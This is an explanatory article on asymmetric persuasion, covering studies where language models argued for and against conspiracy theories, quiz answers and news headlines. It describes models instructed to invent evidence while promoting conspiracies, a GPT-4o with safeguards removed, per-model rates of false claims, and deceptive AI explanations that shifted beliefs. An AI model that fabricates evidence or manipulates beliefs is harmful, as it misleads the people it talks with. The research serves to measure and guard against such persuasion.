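# Asymmetric persuasion: making language models more convincing for true claims than for false ones

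## What it means for persuasion to favour the truth

Asymmetric persuasion is the ability to move people further toward true beliefs than toward false ones. Researchers study it mainly in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because these models can change people's beliefs in a short conversation. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that the models can also argue for whichever side someone assigns them, including conspiracy theories.

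The concept of persuasion does not require truth. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) defines persuasion as a deliberate attempt to influence someone's opinions, beliefs or behaviour through communication. This definition covers both open argument from evidence and manipulation, which works covertly, for example by deception. A model could therefore get a high persuasion score by either method.

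### Language models and their training

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers run it over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web, and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts the next token well. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes the result as a map of the statistical distribution of human language, limited to the patterns in the training text. That text contains good and bad arguments for both true and false claims, and the model learns to continue all of them.

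Post-training is everything developers do after this first stage to turn a text predictor into a usable assistant. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a model trained only to predict text gives the right name, then continues with unrelated scraps of web text. A post-trained model gives the name and the dates of the president's two terms, then stops.

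Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, each answer receives a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward can come from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right, or from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Lambert calls the second kind of reward a proxy at best, and warns that training can optimise it too much. In persuasion training, a reward that counts only how far a listener moved gives the same score for a shift toward a false belief as for an equal shift toward a true one.

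### Measuring a truth advantage

Most persuasion experiments follow the same basic design. A participant, the listener, rates how likely a claim is to be true, usually from 0 to 100. The listener exchanges messages with a persuader told to argue for or against the claim, then rates the claim again. The belief shift is the second rating minus the first. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used a variant with two-choice questions about physics, probability and logic. Participants picked an answer, stated their confidence, discussed the question with an advisor for up to five minutes and then answered again.

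To compare truth with falsehood, it helps to record every rating as belief in the *true* side of the question. Let $\bar{\Delta}_T$ be the mean belief shift among listeners whose persuader argued for the truth, and $\bar{\Delta}_F$ the mean among listeners whose persuader argued for the falsehood. Successful persuasion makes the first number positive and the second negative. The truth advantage $A$ is the mean shift toward the truth in the one group, minus the mean shift away from it in the other:

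$$A = \bar{\Delta}_T - (-\bar{\Delta}_F) = \bar{\Delta}_T + \bar{\Delta}_F$$

An invented example shows how this works and how it can go wrong. Three groups of listeners start with an average belief of 50 in the true claim that sound travels faster through water than through air.

| Group | Before | After | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader argues for the claim | 50 | 64 | +14 |
| Persuader argues against the claim | 50 | 41 | −9 |
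| Conversation about something else | 50 | 54 | +4 |

The persuader's truth advantage is −3 points when measured against the third group. That group drifted 4 points toward the truth though nobody argued with them, perhaps because some remembered a physics lesson when they saw the question again. Compared with this baseline, the persuader added 10 points when arguing for the truth (64 against 54) and took away 13 when arguing for the falsehood (41 against 54). The first two rows alone give an advantage of 14 − 9 = 5 points because they don't account for the drift.

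In general, a drift of $d$ points toward the truth turns a real advantage of $A$ into an apparent one of $A + 2d$, because it adds $d$ points to the persuader's apparent effect when it argues for the truth and subtracts $d$ points when it argues against it. The total distance between the two groups, 23 points here, is the same with or without the drift. An experiment with no baseline can therefore measure quite well how persuasive a model is and still give the wrong result for which side its persuasion favours.

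Costello and colleagues ran no such control group because earlier studies of the same design had found essentially no change among people who talked with the model about an unrelated topic. That is a sensible reason, but the baseline then comes from other samples, and a drift of one point would change the estimated truth advantage by two points.

Starting beliefs cause a related problem. A listener who begins at 90 on a 100-point scale can rise by only 10 points but fall by 90, so a sample that already leans toward the truth will tend to make falsehoods look persuasive. Costello and colleagues asked participants to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, which left room for belief to move in either direction. To correct for chance when the outcome is a switch of answer, Jones and colleagues computed a listener's chance switching rate as $(1-c)/2$, where $c$ is the listener's initial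 confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. By this formula, a listener who is certain never switches by chance, and one with no confidence switches half the time. Chance alone accounted for a switching rate of about 40% on the questions where participants felt least sure, and about 3% on those they had answered correctly and with great confidence.

### From asymmetric weapons to asymmetric persuasion

The vocabulary comes from Scott Alexander's essay on political argument, *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017). Alexander was answering two articles, by Tim Harford and Nathan Robinson, which argued that facts and logic alone had failed to change minds. Harford wanted compelling stories and documentaries, and Robinson wanted rhetoric and emotional appeal. Alexander objected that the other side can use all of these too. A health institute can film a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company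 can film a man who got cancer from asbestos and owes his life to research the company paid for. If both hire good film-makers, Alexander expects both films to convince viewers, whatever the facts are.

Alexander calls such tools symmetric weapons. Rhetoric served both Martin Luther King and Hitler. Violence is also symmetric, because a punch hurts the same whoever throws it. The better cause may have the bigger army, but only because its ideas had already spread by some other means. A side that relies on symmetric weapons can at best "win by coincidence", when it happens to have the better speaker. Alexander thinks logical debate works better for those who are right, because they can present stronger evidence, cite more experts and appeal to more compelling moral principles.

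Alexander limits this advantage to ideal conditions, where everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, and he grants that such conditions may never occur. He also sets minimum standards for a debate that could be productive. Two people with opposing views must be talking to each other by choice, with mutual respect and some willingness to be persuaded, away from a cheering audience, and on a question they have agreed on. Even then, progress is slow and the victories are partial. Alexander calls truth a "weak signal" and compares the mind to a delicate instrument running in the middle of a hurricane, which does a little better than chance. He warns against mistaking symmetric weapons for a long-term solution, but does not tell anyone to give them up.

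A language model instructed to defend an assigned answer meets few of these standards. It cannot concede without breaking its instructions, and if they permit lying, it can use invented facts to imitate logical debate. Alexander's argument therefore gives no reason to expect a model that argues fluently to favour the truth by default, though it does suggest the conditions a conversation would have to meet for that to happen. Alexander also complains that good debate does not scale, but this objection looks weaker now that a chatbot can hold patient one-to-one conversations with millions of people.

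An asymmetry can also favour the wrong side, which in the terms used above means that the truth advantage is negative. *Asymmetric Weapons*, Yoav Ravid's entry in the glossary of the online forum LessWrong, records a warning from Davis Kingsley that some strategies work better for "the bad guys".

Lukas Finnveden applied the idea to AI in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay on how AI might improve the ways a society forms its beliefs. Finnveden defines asymmetric persuasion by comparing how well an AI can persuade people of true things with how well it can persuade them of anything. The first should be high relative to the second because it is typically better for people to believe true things than false ones.

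The ratio of a model's effect when arguing for truths to its effect when arguing for falsehoods determines how often it can be used for falsehoods before it leaves people worse informed. The difference $A$ doesn't show this, so it is worth looking at both, and the two can rank models differently. Suppose one model moves listeners 2 points when arguing for truths and 1 point when arguing for falsehoods, while another moves them 20 and 15. The second model has the larger difference, 5 points against 1, but the smaller ratio. If people use both models to argue for falsehoods twice as often as for truths, the first breaks even (2 points gained, 2 lost) and the second does net damage (20 gained, 30 lost).

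Finnveden's essay also makes a wider case based on the stakes. AI will eventually do much of the work of finding things out and passing them on, and Finnveden thinks most of the risk of an AI takeover, or of human extinction, comes from "unforced errors" by powerful people who want neither but underestimate the danger. Finnveden's estimate of the probability of takeover would more than halve if people were going to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. A good or bad start may also reinforce itself, because people who reason badly have trouble telling which tools would help them reason better. These are one person's judgements, and Finnveden presents the argument about self-reinforcement as plausible rather than solid.

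Finnveden also explains why the asymmetry might not arrive unaided: it is easier to measure whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have persuaded them of something true. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and the easy score is the one that ignores truth. The remedies Finnveden discusses work largely through the listener. People could become more sceptical of unsupported statements from an AI and still accept statements that come with an argument broken into steps they can spot-check. Methods that draw out what a model itself takes to be true would help too. Practice at tasks such as forecasting could push the same way, but only if developers look for truth-seeking methods and don't simply train for persuasiveness. (Finnveden has proposals for laws and independent evaluators as well.)

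Some encouraging evidence was already available in 2024. Finnveden pointed to Web of Lies, a Google DeepMind test of how well models shift people's beliefs, in which the models of the time seemed significantly better at persuading people of true claims than of false ones. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's technical report on one of its open models, described the same pattern in a sample of 100 people. Whether such a gap would last depends on what causes it.

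### Where an advantage could come from

One possibility is that persuasion favours the truth because listeners catch bad arguments. Costello and colleagues set out the case that people are less gullible than many assume and that strong arguments move them more than weak ones. But to catch a bad argument, listeners need something like knowledge of the subject or the time to ask a second question. Jones and colleagues found hardly any truth advantage among listeners who were unsure of their answer and a clear one among those who were already confident, so this kind of advantage would be weakest where people most want advice.

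A persuader might also have better material for true claims, since there is usually more evidence for something that happened than for something that didn't, and the pieces fit together. In one experimental question, Jones and colleagues asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half of its day-10 size. The answer is day 9. A persuader assigned day 5 has to defend an arithmetical impossibility, and the model often gave up. Most false claims are far easier to defend. Costello and colleagues point out that an argument may need only *ostensible* facts, statements that sound factual whether or not they are. A persuader free to invent them might even do better with falsehoods, since it can make up whatever evidence would be most convincing.

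The remaining possibility is that the model may argue less well for falsehoods, or refuse to argue for them at all. A model might move listeners 10 points whenever it argues, whether the claim is true or false, but refuse 30% of requests to argue for false claims. If a refusal moves nobody, the model's average effect for false claims is 7 points and its truth advantage is 3 points, even though its false arguments are as persuasive as its true ones. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published persuasion tests on the same fifteen models and concluded that persuasion scores mix a model's ability to persuade with its willingness to do so. One model, Claude Fable 5.1, came first on two of the tests and last on another.

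Instead of refusing, a model can concede partway through a conversation. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the models conceded in 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a false answer, and in 1 of 1,467 where they had to defend a true one. Jones and colleagues caution against reading too much into results recomputed without these conversations, because a model may concede precisely when it meets a well-informed and stubborn listener, whom it would have failed to persuade anyway.

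The same effect can take subtler forms. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for the side they favour. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the true answer was always the one the model would have given if asked directly, so their data on models cannot show whether the advantage came from the answer being true or from the model favouring it. If it came from the model favouring the answer, the advantage would vanish on any question where the model is mistaken, and a developer could reverse it by training the model to favour the false answer.

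The two averages in the formula are not enough to tell these explanations apart, but comparing a conversation with a bare hint helps. When Jones and colleagues gave listeners no feedback on the advisor's accuracy, conversation persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with a true answer and 48% of those who disagreed with a false one. A one-line message that only stated the answer persuaded 25% and 32% respectively. So something in the exchange of arguments favoured the true answers, beyond any plausibility they had on sight. The comparison doesn't show whether listeners judged the arguments well, the evidence for true answers was better, or the advocate argued less hard for false ones.

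## Experiments in which one model argued for and against conspiracy theories

Researchers first tested debunking, or arguing against conspiracy theories. Many psychologists had thought that people believe these theories to satisfy needs, such as a wish for control or certainty, and had concluded that facts could do little to change their minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts had failed because the rebuttals were too general. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and each has different evidence in mind, so a general rebuttal misses most of it. A language model can respond to the evidence each person brings up.

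The participants were 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into one sentence, and the participant rated their belief in that sentence. Some participants then had three rounds of conversation with the model, which was instructed to talk them out of the theory. A control group talked with it about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats.

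In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 21% of its starting level after debunking and by 1% in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points. In the second, it fell by 19% and 3%, a difference of 12.3 points. Participants in the first experiment reported about the same level of belief ten days and two months later as they had right after the conversation. A professional fact-checker hired by the researchers rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the model as true and one as misleading.

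The exact figures call for some caution because *Science* attached an editorial expression of concern to the paper in 2026. *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* (Phelan, 2026) lists reporting inconsistencies, problems with the public dataset that made some values hard to reproduce, and differences between the screening criteria in the paper and those in the published analysis. The authors say their findings hold up in a reanalysis, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) also found that debunking lowered belief, by about 7 points relative to a control conversation. It tested debunking within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk,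 and found mixed evidence that the effect carried over to later events.

None of this showed whether the model succeeded because it was right. About 1% of the participants in the 2024 study had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. The model did not significantly lower their belief, but the group was so small that the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. Costello and colleagues wrote that a key outstanding question was how persuasive AI is with true content compared with false content.

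### The same conversation in two directions

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues took up that question in the 2026 paper on promoting conspiracies. Its July 2026 version reports four experiments with 3,996 American participants in total. The researchers assigned each person at random to a model that argued against a conspiracy theory or to one that argued for it, which they call bunking. The two sets of instructions were identical apart from the target. In three of the experiments, they told the model to build the most compelling case it could, to speak as a confident expert, and to invent evidence if it wished. (The remaining experiment, the third, replaced the permission to invent evidence with an instruction to be truthful, and belongs with the remedies discussed later.)

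Participants had to choose a theory they were unsure about. This left room for their ratings to rise or fall, and it let the researchers assign anyone to hear arguments for the theory or against it. There is little point in arguing for a theory with a firm believer or against it with a firm sceptic, so if participants had held firm views, the model would have argued for theories with sceptics and against them with believers. The experiment would then have compared two kinds of people as well as two kinds of argument. Each participant gave reasons for partly believing the theory and for partly doubting it, and a language model checked that the ambivalence was genuine. Only people who rated the theory strictly between 25 and 75 went on to the conversation.

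Because of this choice, the results apply only to people who are undecided about the theory in question. The 2024 study shows that debunking also works on believers, but these experiments did not test whether bunking works on people who reject a theory. Most people reject outlandish theories, so the overall effect of a bunking chatbot would depend heavily on how it influences them. The researchers list work on sceptics and entrenched believers as a next step.

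The researchers' fact-check rated 91% of the conspiracy theories that participants chose as false and 2% as true. Debunking therefore nearly always meant arguing for the truth, so the gap between the two groups is a reasonable estimate of the truth advantage for this kind of claim. Common topics included the Kennedy assassination, the Moon landings, the September 11 attacks and the hypothesis that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which is still in dispute.

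It's less clear how far the estimate extends to other false claims. In almost every conversation, the false side asserted that a hidden plot existed and the true side denied it. If people find an intriguing story easier to accept than to give up, or the reverse, this design cannot separate that tendency from the effect of truth. People have also spent decades arguing for the popular theories, and many of their arguments will have been in the model's training text. A false claim chosen at random, such as a wrong answer to a physics question, has no such literature.

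The conversations were short, with a median length of about five or six minutes in the first three experiments and about ten in the last. Each began with the participant's own description of the theory. Participants typically sent four or five messages, about 120 words in all, while the model wrote about 820 words per conversation in the first experiment and about 2,580 in the fourth.

### Average shifts and large shifts

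The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed so that it would rarely refuse. Arguing for a conspiracy theory ("bunking") raised belief in it by 13.6 points, and arguing against it ("debunking") lowered belief by 12.1. In the second experiment, which used the standard GPT-4o available to customers, bunking raised belief by 11.9 points and debunking lowered it by 12.9. Neither experiment showed a statistically significant difference between the sizes of the two effects. The standard safeguards made little practical difference once the instructions allowed the model to lie.

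The two results correspond to truth advantages of −1.5 and +1.0 points. The third experiment was about as large as the second, and the margins of error in its two groups imply that the gap between them is uncertain by about 3 points. Experiments of this size would therefore probably have missed a truth advantage of a point or two in GPT-4o, but would very likely have detected one of 6 or 8 points.

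The lack of a control group in 2026 adds some uncertainty. The percentages that Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 suggest that belief in their control groups fell by roughly 1 point in one experiment and 2 in the other. The same drift in 2026 would mean that the real truth advantage was 2 to 4 points lower than the measured one, which would put falsehood slightly ahead. But the 2024 participants all started above the midpoint, and high ratings tend to fall a little when measured again. Ratings that start near the middle of the scale should drift less.

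Bunking and debunking changed belief by similar amounts on average, but bunking did so through fewer large shifts and more moderate ones. Among debunked participants, 16% moved by 40 points or more in the intended direction, compared with 7% of bunked participants. Those 16% contributed at least 6.4 points to the average effect of debunking, about half of it, so the other debunked participants moved by at most about 7 points on average.

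This may be a more limited truth advantage, since a 40-point shift can turn an undecided person into someone who rejects the theory. Perhaps a single fact convinced some participants in the debunking group that the theory was false, though the experiments don't test this. The limits of the scale could also contribute to the gap, since someone who starts at 65 can't rise by 40 points. But the average starting belief in the third experiment was only slightly above 50, so these limits are unlikely to account for most of the gap.

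Some participants were much easier to persuade than others. In pooled data from all four experiments, the estimated gap between belief after bunking and belief after debunking was 17.5 points for the quarter of participants who were hardest to persuade and 39.1 for the quarter who were easiest. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Political identification, religiosity, race and age were not reliably related to susceptibility. The gap also varied by theory, averaging 38.7 points for the idea that September 11 was an inside job and 18.3 for a cover-up at Area 51, the US military site that features in many stories about aliens.

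The result about trust implies that if a campaign simply raised people's trust in AI, it would make chatbots more persuasive for both true and false claims, without giving the true ones an advantage.

### Correction after bunking

The researchers could not ethically let people leave with a false belief that the experiment had strengthened. So everyone in the bunking group read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood they had probably seen false claims. They then had a second conversation with a new copy of a model. This copy had the full transcript of the first conversation, including the instructions given to the first model, and was told to identify and rebut each false claim.

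When participants rated the theory a third time, after the correction, they typically believed it less than they had before the bunking. In the fourth experiment, the debunked participants also had a corrective conversation, but the effect of the debunking persisted. A second conversation that checked the first therefore removed the effect of the falsehoods but not that of the true arguments.

This is encouraging, but the conditions were close to ideal. Outside an experiment, people who talk with a misleading chatbot rarely get a notice about it right afterwards, and fact-checkers seldom have the chatbot's private instructions. The notice also made obvious which answer the researchers now considered correct, so some participants may have lowered their rating to look sensible. Others may have lowered it because of the notice alone, and the experiment has no group that read the notice without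 having the second conversation.

Because participants were corrected immediately, these experiments also didn't measure how long the effects of bunking last without a correction. The 2024 study followed debunked participants for two months. Although bunking and debunking shifted beliefs equally on the day, debunking would have a considerable truth advantage over time if beliefs produced by bunking faded within a week, for instance because people looked the claims up, but not if they lasted as long as those produced by debunking. Testing this directly would mean leaving participants misinformed for weeks, so the evidence will probably have to come from less harmful false claims.

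### Ratings of the AI

The paper appears to contradict itself about what participants thought of the AI. In the first two experiments, people rated the bunking AI as more informative and more collaborative than the debunking AI, and their trust in AI rose more after bunking. According to the discussion, they also found the bunking AI's arguments stronger. But the paper reports the opposite result when it pools all four experiments and includes only the conversations in which the model argued its assigned side. In that analysis, a combined score for argument strength, informativeness, collaborativeness and impartiality is 0.23 standard deviations higher after debunking than after bunking, and trust is 0.09 standard deviations higher.

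About half of the pooled participants were in the first two experiments, so both findings could be correct only if participants in the last two favoured debunking by nearly half a standard deviation or more. A reversed label somewhere in the analysis would be a simpler explanation. Even if the pooled difference is right, it is fairly small, so a participant's good opinion of the AI was a poor guide to whether it had told the truth.

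### Newer models

The fourth experiment had 1,272 participants and used four of the most advanced models of the time. The researchers kept each company's standard safeguards and allowed the models to invent evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused to bunk. The other three models complied in 88% to 97% of bunking conversations. The table shows the average shift in belief in the conspiracy theory, and the truth advantage without correction for drift.

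| Model | Bunking | Debunking | Truth advantage | False claims when bunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | +23.2 | −17.1 | −6.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | +16.1 | −25.3 | +9.2 | 89% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | +20.9 | −18.5 | −2.4 | 82% |

Claude moved people further when it argued for the conspiracy, and Gemini moved them further when it argued against it. Both gaps are only moderately larger than their margins of error, which are roughly 5 points for Claude and 8 for Gemini. Grok's gap is well within its margin of error. The average gap across the three models is almost exactly zero. This fits the results for GPT-4o and suggests that AI models are not generally more persuasive when they argue for the truth on this kind of topic.

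A rough calculation suggests that refusals explain only part of Gemini's advantage. Gemini failed to argue for the conspiracy in about 12% of bunking conversations. Even if those conversations lowered belief by 15 points on average, the other 88% would need to have raised it by only about 20 points to give the overall increase of 16.1 points. An increase of 20 points is still about 5 points smaller than the decrease Gemini achieved by debunking, although with groups of this size a 5-point gap could easily be chance.

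All three models moved people further than GPT-4o had, in both directions. Their greater ability could have contributed, but so could two other differences between the experiments. The conversations were about twice as long as those with the standard GPT-4o, and the participants were younger, with an average age in the late forties instead of the late fifties.

Newer models have since replaced all of the ones in these experiments, so the figures for each are now mainly of historical interest. Google upgraded Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro while the researchers were still collecting data. The finding most likely to stay relevant is that models of the same generation differed widely, so only testing can show whether a new model favours the truth.

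### What participants were willing to post

In the same experiment, the researchers tested whether a change in private belief also changes what people say in public. Before the conversation, each participant wrote an imaginary social media post about their chosen theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. Afterwards, they wrote and rated another. Five language models scored the stance of each post from 0 (against the theory) to 100 (for it), and the researchers used the median.

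Their main measure combines the stance $s$ with the likelihood of sharing $p$, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$w = (s - 50) \times p$$

The result $w$ runs from −50 to +50. A strongly pro-conspiracy post with a stance of 90 and a 20% chance of being shared scores 8. A milder post with a stance of 70 and an 80% chance scores 16, because it would do more to spread the theory. The researchers also report a simpler version, which counts the people on each side who are more than 50% likely to share a post.

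Debunking had a large effect on what participants would post. The share who would post in favour of the conspiracy fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Bunking by Claude and Grok raised the share who would post in favour by 8.8 and 8.5 points, both just short of statistical significance. Bunking by Gemini raised it by about 4 points, which could easily be chance. Claude's bunking changed private belief the most, but it reduced the share who would post against the conspiracy by only 5.5 points.

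Among conversations in which the model argued its assigned side, debunking shifted posts about three times as far as bunking did. The paper also gives a ratio of 28 for the full sample, but that figure is a poor measure of how people respond to bunking. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the conspiracies it was supposed to promote, and the people who talked with it became much less willing to post in favour of them. This cancelled most of the effect of the other three models, so the ratio is large because the total bunking effect it divides by is near zero.

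Changes in participants' beliefs only partly explain the changes in their weighted posting scores. The correlation between the two was 0.41 after bunking and 0.34 after debunking. Debunking kept its advantage even among participants whose belief had not moved toward the AI's side. Some of them evidently still believed the theory as much as before but became less willing to say so in public.

The researchers suggest that people are more cautious about spreading something that may be false than about believing it, citing earlier findings that most people don't want to share inaccurate content and that doing so harms their reputation. On this account, debunking gives people a reason not to share a conspiracy theory even if it doesn't convince them, while bunking makes the theory seem more likely but doesn't remove the risk of looking foolish. The truth advantage would then come from the reputational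 harm of being wrong in public, and it would shrink in a community where posting the theory earns approval.

Participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted and gone along with it. The researchers cite earlier work that found little sign of this in online experiments. They also argue that any pressure to please would have been equal in the two groups, and that bunking changed belief while hardly changing posts, so a wish to please cannot explain the gap. The argument about posts is weaker than it looks, because the pressure may differ between the two measures. Moving a slider toward a conspiracy theory is less embarrassing than writing a post in its favour that a researcher will read. Embarrassment could therefore produce the gap in the experiment, but it could also restrain people on a real platform, where friends and employers may be reading, so the gap might exist there too.

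The other weakness is that the experiment measured only intentions to share, because the researchers did not want to induce people to spread conspiracy theories. They cite studies in which stated intentions to share tracked real behaviour on social media reasonably well. If the result also holds for actual posting, debunking chatbots could influence public discussion more than bunking chatbots do, even where both change equally many minds. However, committed believers probably have the strongest motive to post, and the experiment excluded them.

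## When true claims persuade more than false ones

The models that argued about conspiracy theories were about as convincing on the false side as on the true one. Results from experiments with quiz questions, reasoning puzzles and news headlines range from a clear advantage for truth to a clear advantage for falsehood. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in how much the listeners already knew and how the researchers scored the results.

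### Prior knowledge in a paid quiz

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran a quiz with 1,242 participants. Of these, 888 answered ten two-choice questions each (trivia, illusions and forecasts) and earned money for correct answers. About a fifth of them worked alone. The rest discussed each question over live chat with a persuader, which was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant who earned money for persuading the quiz taker. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the correct answer on about half of the questions and for the wrong one on the rest. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might give unhelpful input.

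Quiz takers chose the correct answer 88.6% of the time when Claude argued for it, and the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for that instead. The rates for human persuaders were 85.1% and 35.4%. These gaps, 43 points for Claude and 50 for humans, overstate the advantage of arguing for the truth, because an agreement rate also counts people who would have given that answer anyway. Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right, so without any persuasion about 70% would have chosen the correct answer and 30% the wrong one. That gap of 40 points, which comes from what people already knew, accounts for nearly all of Claude's.

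The change in accuracy compared with working alone is a better measure of the persuaders' effect. The table includes a follow-up with DeepSeek v3 that used questions about finance and conspiracy theories instead of forecasts.

| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Change when arguing for the truth | Change when arguing for the falsehood | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | +12.2 | −15.1 | −2.9 |
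| Humans | 70.2% | +7.8 | −7.8 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | +8.3 | −17.5 | −9.2 |

Claude's truth advantage of −2.9 points is well within the margin of error. The published figures are also inconsistent. In a two-choice quiz, agreeing with a persuader who argues for the correct answer is the same as answering correctly, so Claude's agreement rate of 88.6% in those conversations should equal the accuracy, which Liu and colleagues report as 82.4%. If the agreement rates are correct, Claude's truth advantage is +2.5 points instead of −2.9, and the humans' is about 9 points instead of 0. Claude's is close to zero either way, but the humans' is uncertain.

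The table also understates how persuasive arguments for the truth were, because fewer people could be corrected than misled, a limitation that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Out of 100 quiz takers, about 70 would have been right without help, so an honest persuader could correct only the other 30, while a dishonest one could mislead 70. Claude won over a net 12 of the 30 when it was honest (41%) and a net 15 of the 70 when it was dishonest (22%). Per person who disagreed with it, Claude was nearly twice as effective when arguing for the truth.

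To put this generally, let $b$ be the share of people who are right beforehand, $p_T$ the share of mistaken listeners whom the persuader corrects when arguing for the truth, and $p_F$ the share of correct listeners whom it misleads when arguing for the falsehood. Then the truth advantage in accuracy is

$$A = (1-b)\,p_T - b\,p_F$$

With $b = 0.702$, $p_T$ must be about 2.4 times $p_F$ for $A$ to reach zero, and Claude's ratio was 1.9. The same conversations therefore show a truth advantage per disagreeing listener but none for the quiz as a whole. The first result is more relevant to whether true arguments are better at changing minds, and the second to whether a chatbot that argues both sides leaves people better informed. If one study reports only the first and another only the second, they can seem to contradict each other when they don't.

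### Deceptive explanations of headlines

The same limit on how far ratings can move may explain why one study found falsehood more persuasive. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports 23,840 ratings from 1,192 people. The 2025 conference version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, covers only the 589 who rated news headlines. Each participant rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict on each one and could then revise the rating. Half of the verdicts were wrong. About half of the participants also saw a short explanation with each verdict, written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

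Deceptive explanations changed participants' ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. But these figures compare the absolute size of the changes. If participants' first ratings already leaned toward the truth, deceptive explanations had more room to move them, and this alone could produce the result.

The explanations also had less effect than the study's title suggests. A wrong verdict with no explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, so the verdict alone accounted for about 70% of each total effect. Participants apparently deferred to what looked like an automatic fact-checker.

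One finding suggests a way for truth to gain an advantage. Danry and colleagues classed an explanation as logically valid if its truth would guarantee the verdict. Belief in a false headline was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation for it was invalid than when it was valid. For true headlines, the difference was not significant. People can notice a missing step in an argument without knowing the facts, but a persuader who is free to invent facts can always supply that step. For example, the claim that a plane's black box is painted matte black is a valid reason to believe that the box is black, but real flight recorders are bright orange. The 2024 version of the study presents the matte black explanation as honest and the orange one as deceptive, so its results for trivia call for some caution.

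### Listeners who are confident and right

Jones and colleagues measured how often the model changed the minds of listeners who disagreed with it. To find out when truth has an advantage, they pooled 677 conversations with such listeners in which the model's earlier record did not indicate whether it was now telling the truth. The model persuaded the listener 81% of the time when it argued for the true answer and 71% when it argued for the false one.

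The truth advantage averaged 10 points, but it varied widely with listeners' confidence. A curve fitted to the data puts it at about 1 point for people who were 50% confident in their original answer and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident. This variation also explains why single experiments from the same laboratory disagreed. In the first, the main test used the question each participant felt least sure about, and the model did slightly better with false answers than with true ones (82% against 76%, a difference that could easily be chance).

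Confidence made people harder to persuade mainly when they were right. As confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the model's success rate at persuading people to abandon a right answer fell from 82% to 60%. For people who started with a wrong answer and heard a case for the right one, it fell only from 83% to 77%. The most likely reason is that people who are confident in a right answer often have some understanding of why it is right, which helps them find the fault in the opposing argument.

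People can't tell from how confident they feel which group they are in. In these experiments, participants gave only 21% of their answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

People can know a subject well without knowing the answer to a particular question. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade in those subjects. In the headline study, people who said they knew more about a topic were more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as a possible cause, but note that they had no objective test of knowledge to check this.

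Even between people, true claims lose nearly all their advantage when listeners have nothing to check them against. In *Why Don't People Lie More?* (2025), Gneezy and Serra-Garcia had 100 students each record two short videos, one about a real news story and one about a story they made up. Viewers, who earned money for guessing correctly, believed 56% of the true videos and 52% of the false ones. The students had predicted the rate for false videos almost exactly (51%) but overestimated the rate for true ones (67%).

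The prior-knowledge explanation is also consistent with the results on conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues selected people who were unsure about a theory, and this explanation predicts little or no truth advantage for such people.

However, listeners' knowledge seems to help true claims persuade only in conversation. Jones and colleagues also tested one-line hints, which gave true answers no advantage even with very confident listeners, perhaps because a bare answer contains no faulty reasoning to catch.

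### Feedback and track records

People who can't judge an argument might still be able to judge the adviser by its record. To test this, Jones and colleagues gave participants an AI adviser that was either right or wrong about all of the first four questions, then looked at how they responded to its advice on the fifth. In their third experiment, the adviser always argued for the wrong answer to a fifth question that the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence. The table shows how often it persuaded participants.

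| | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Participants saw no correct answers | 38% | 48% |

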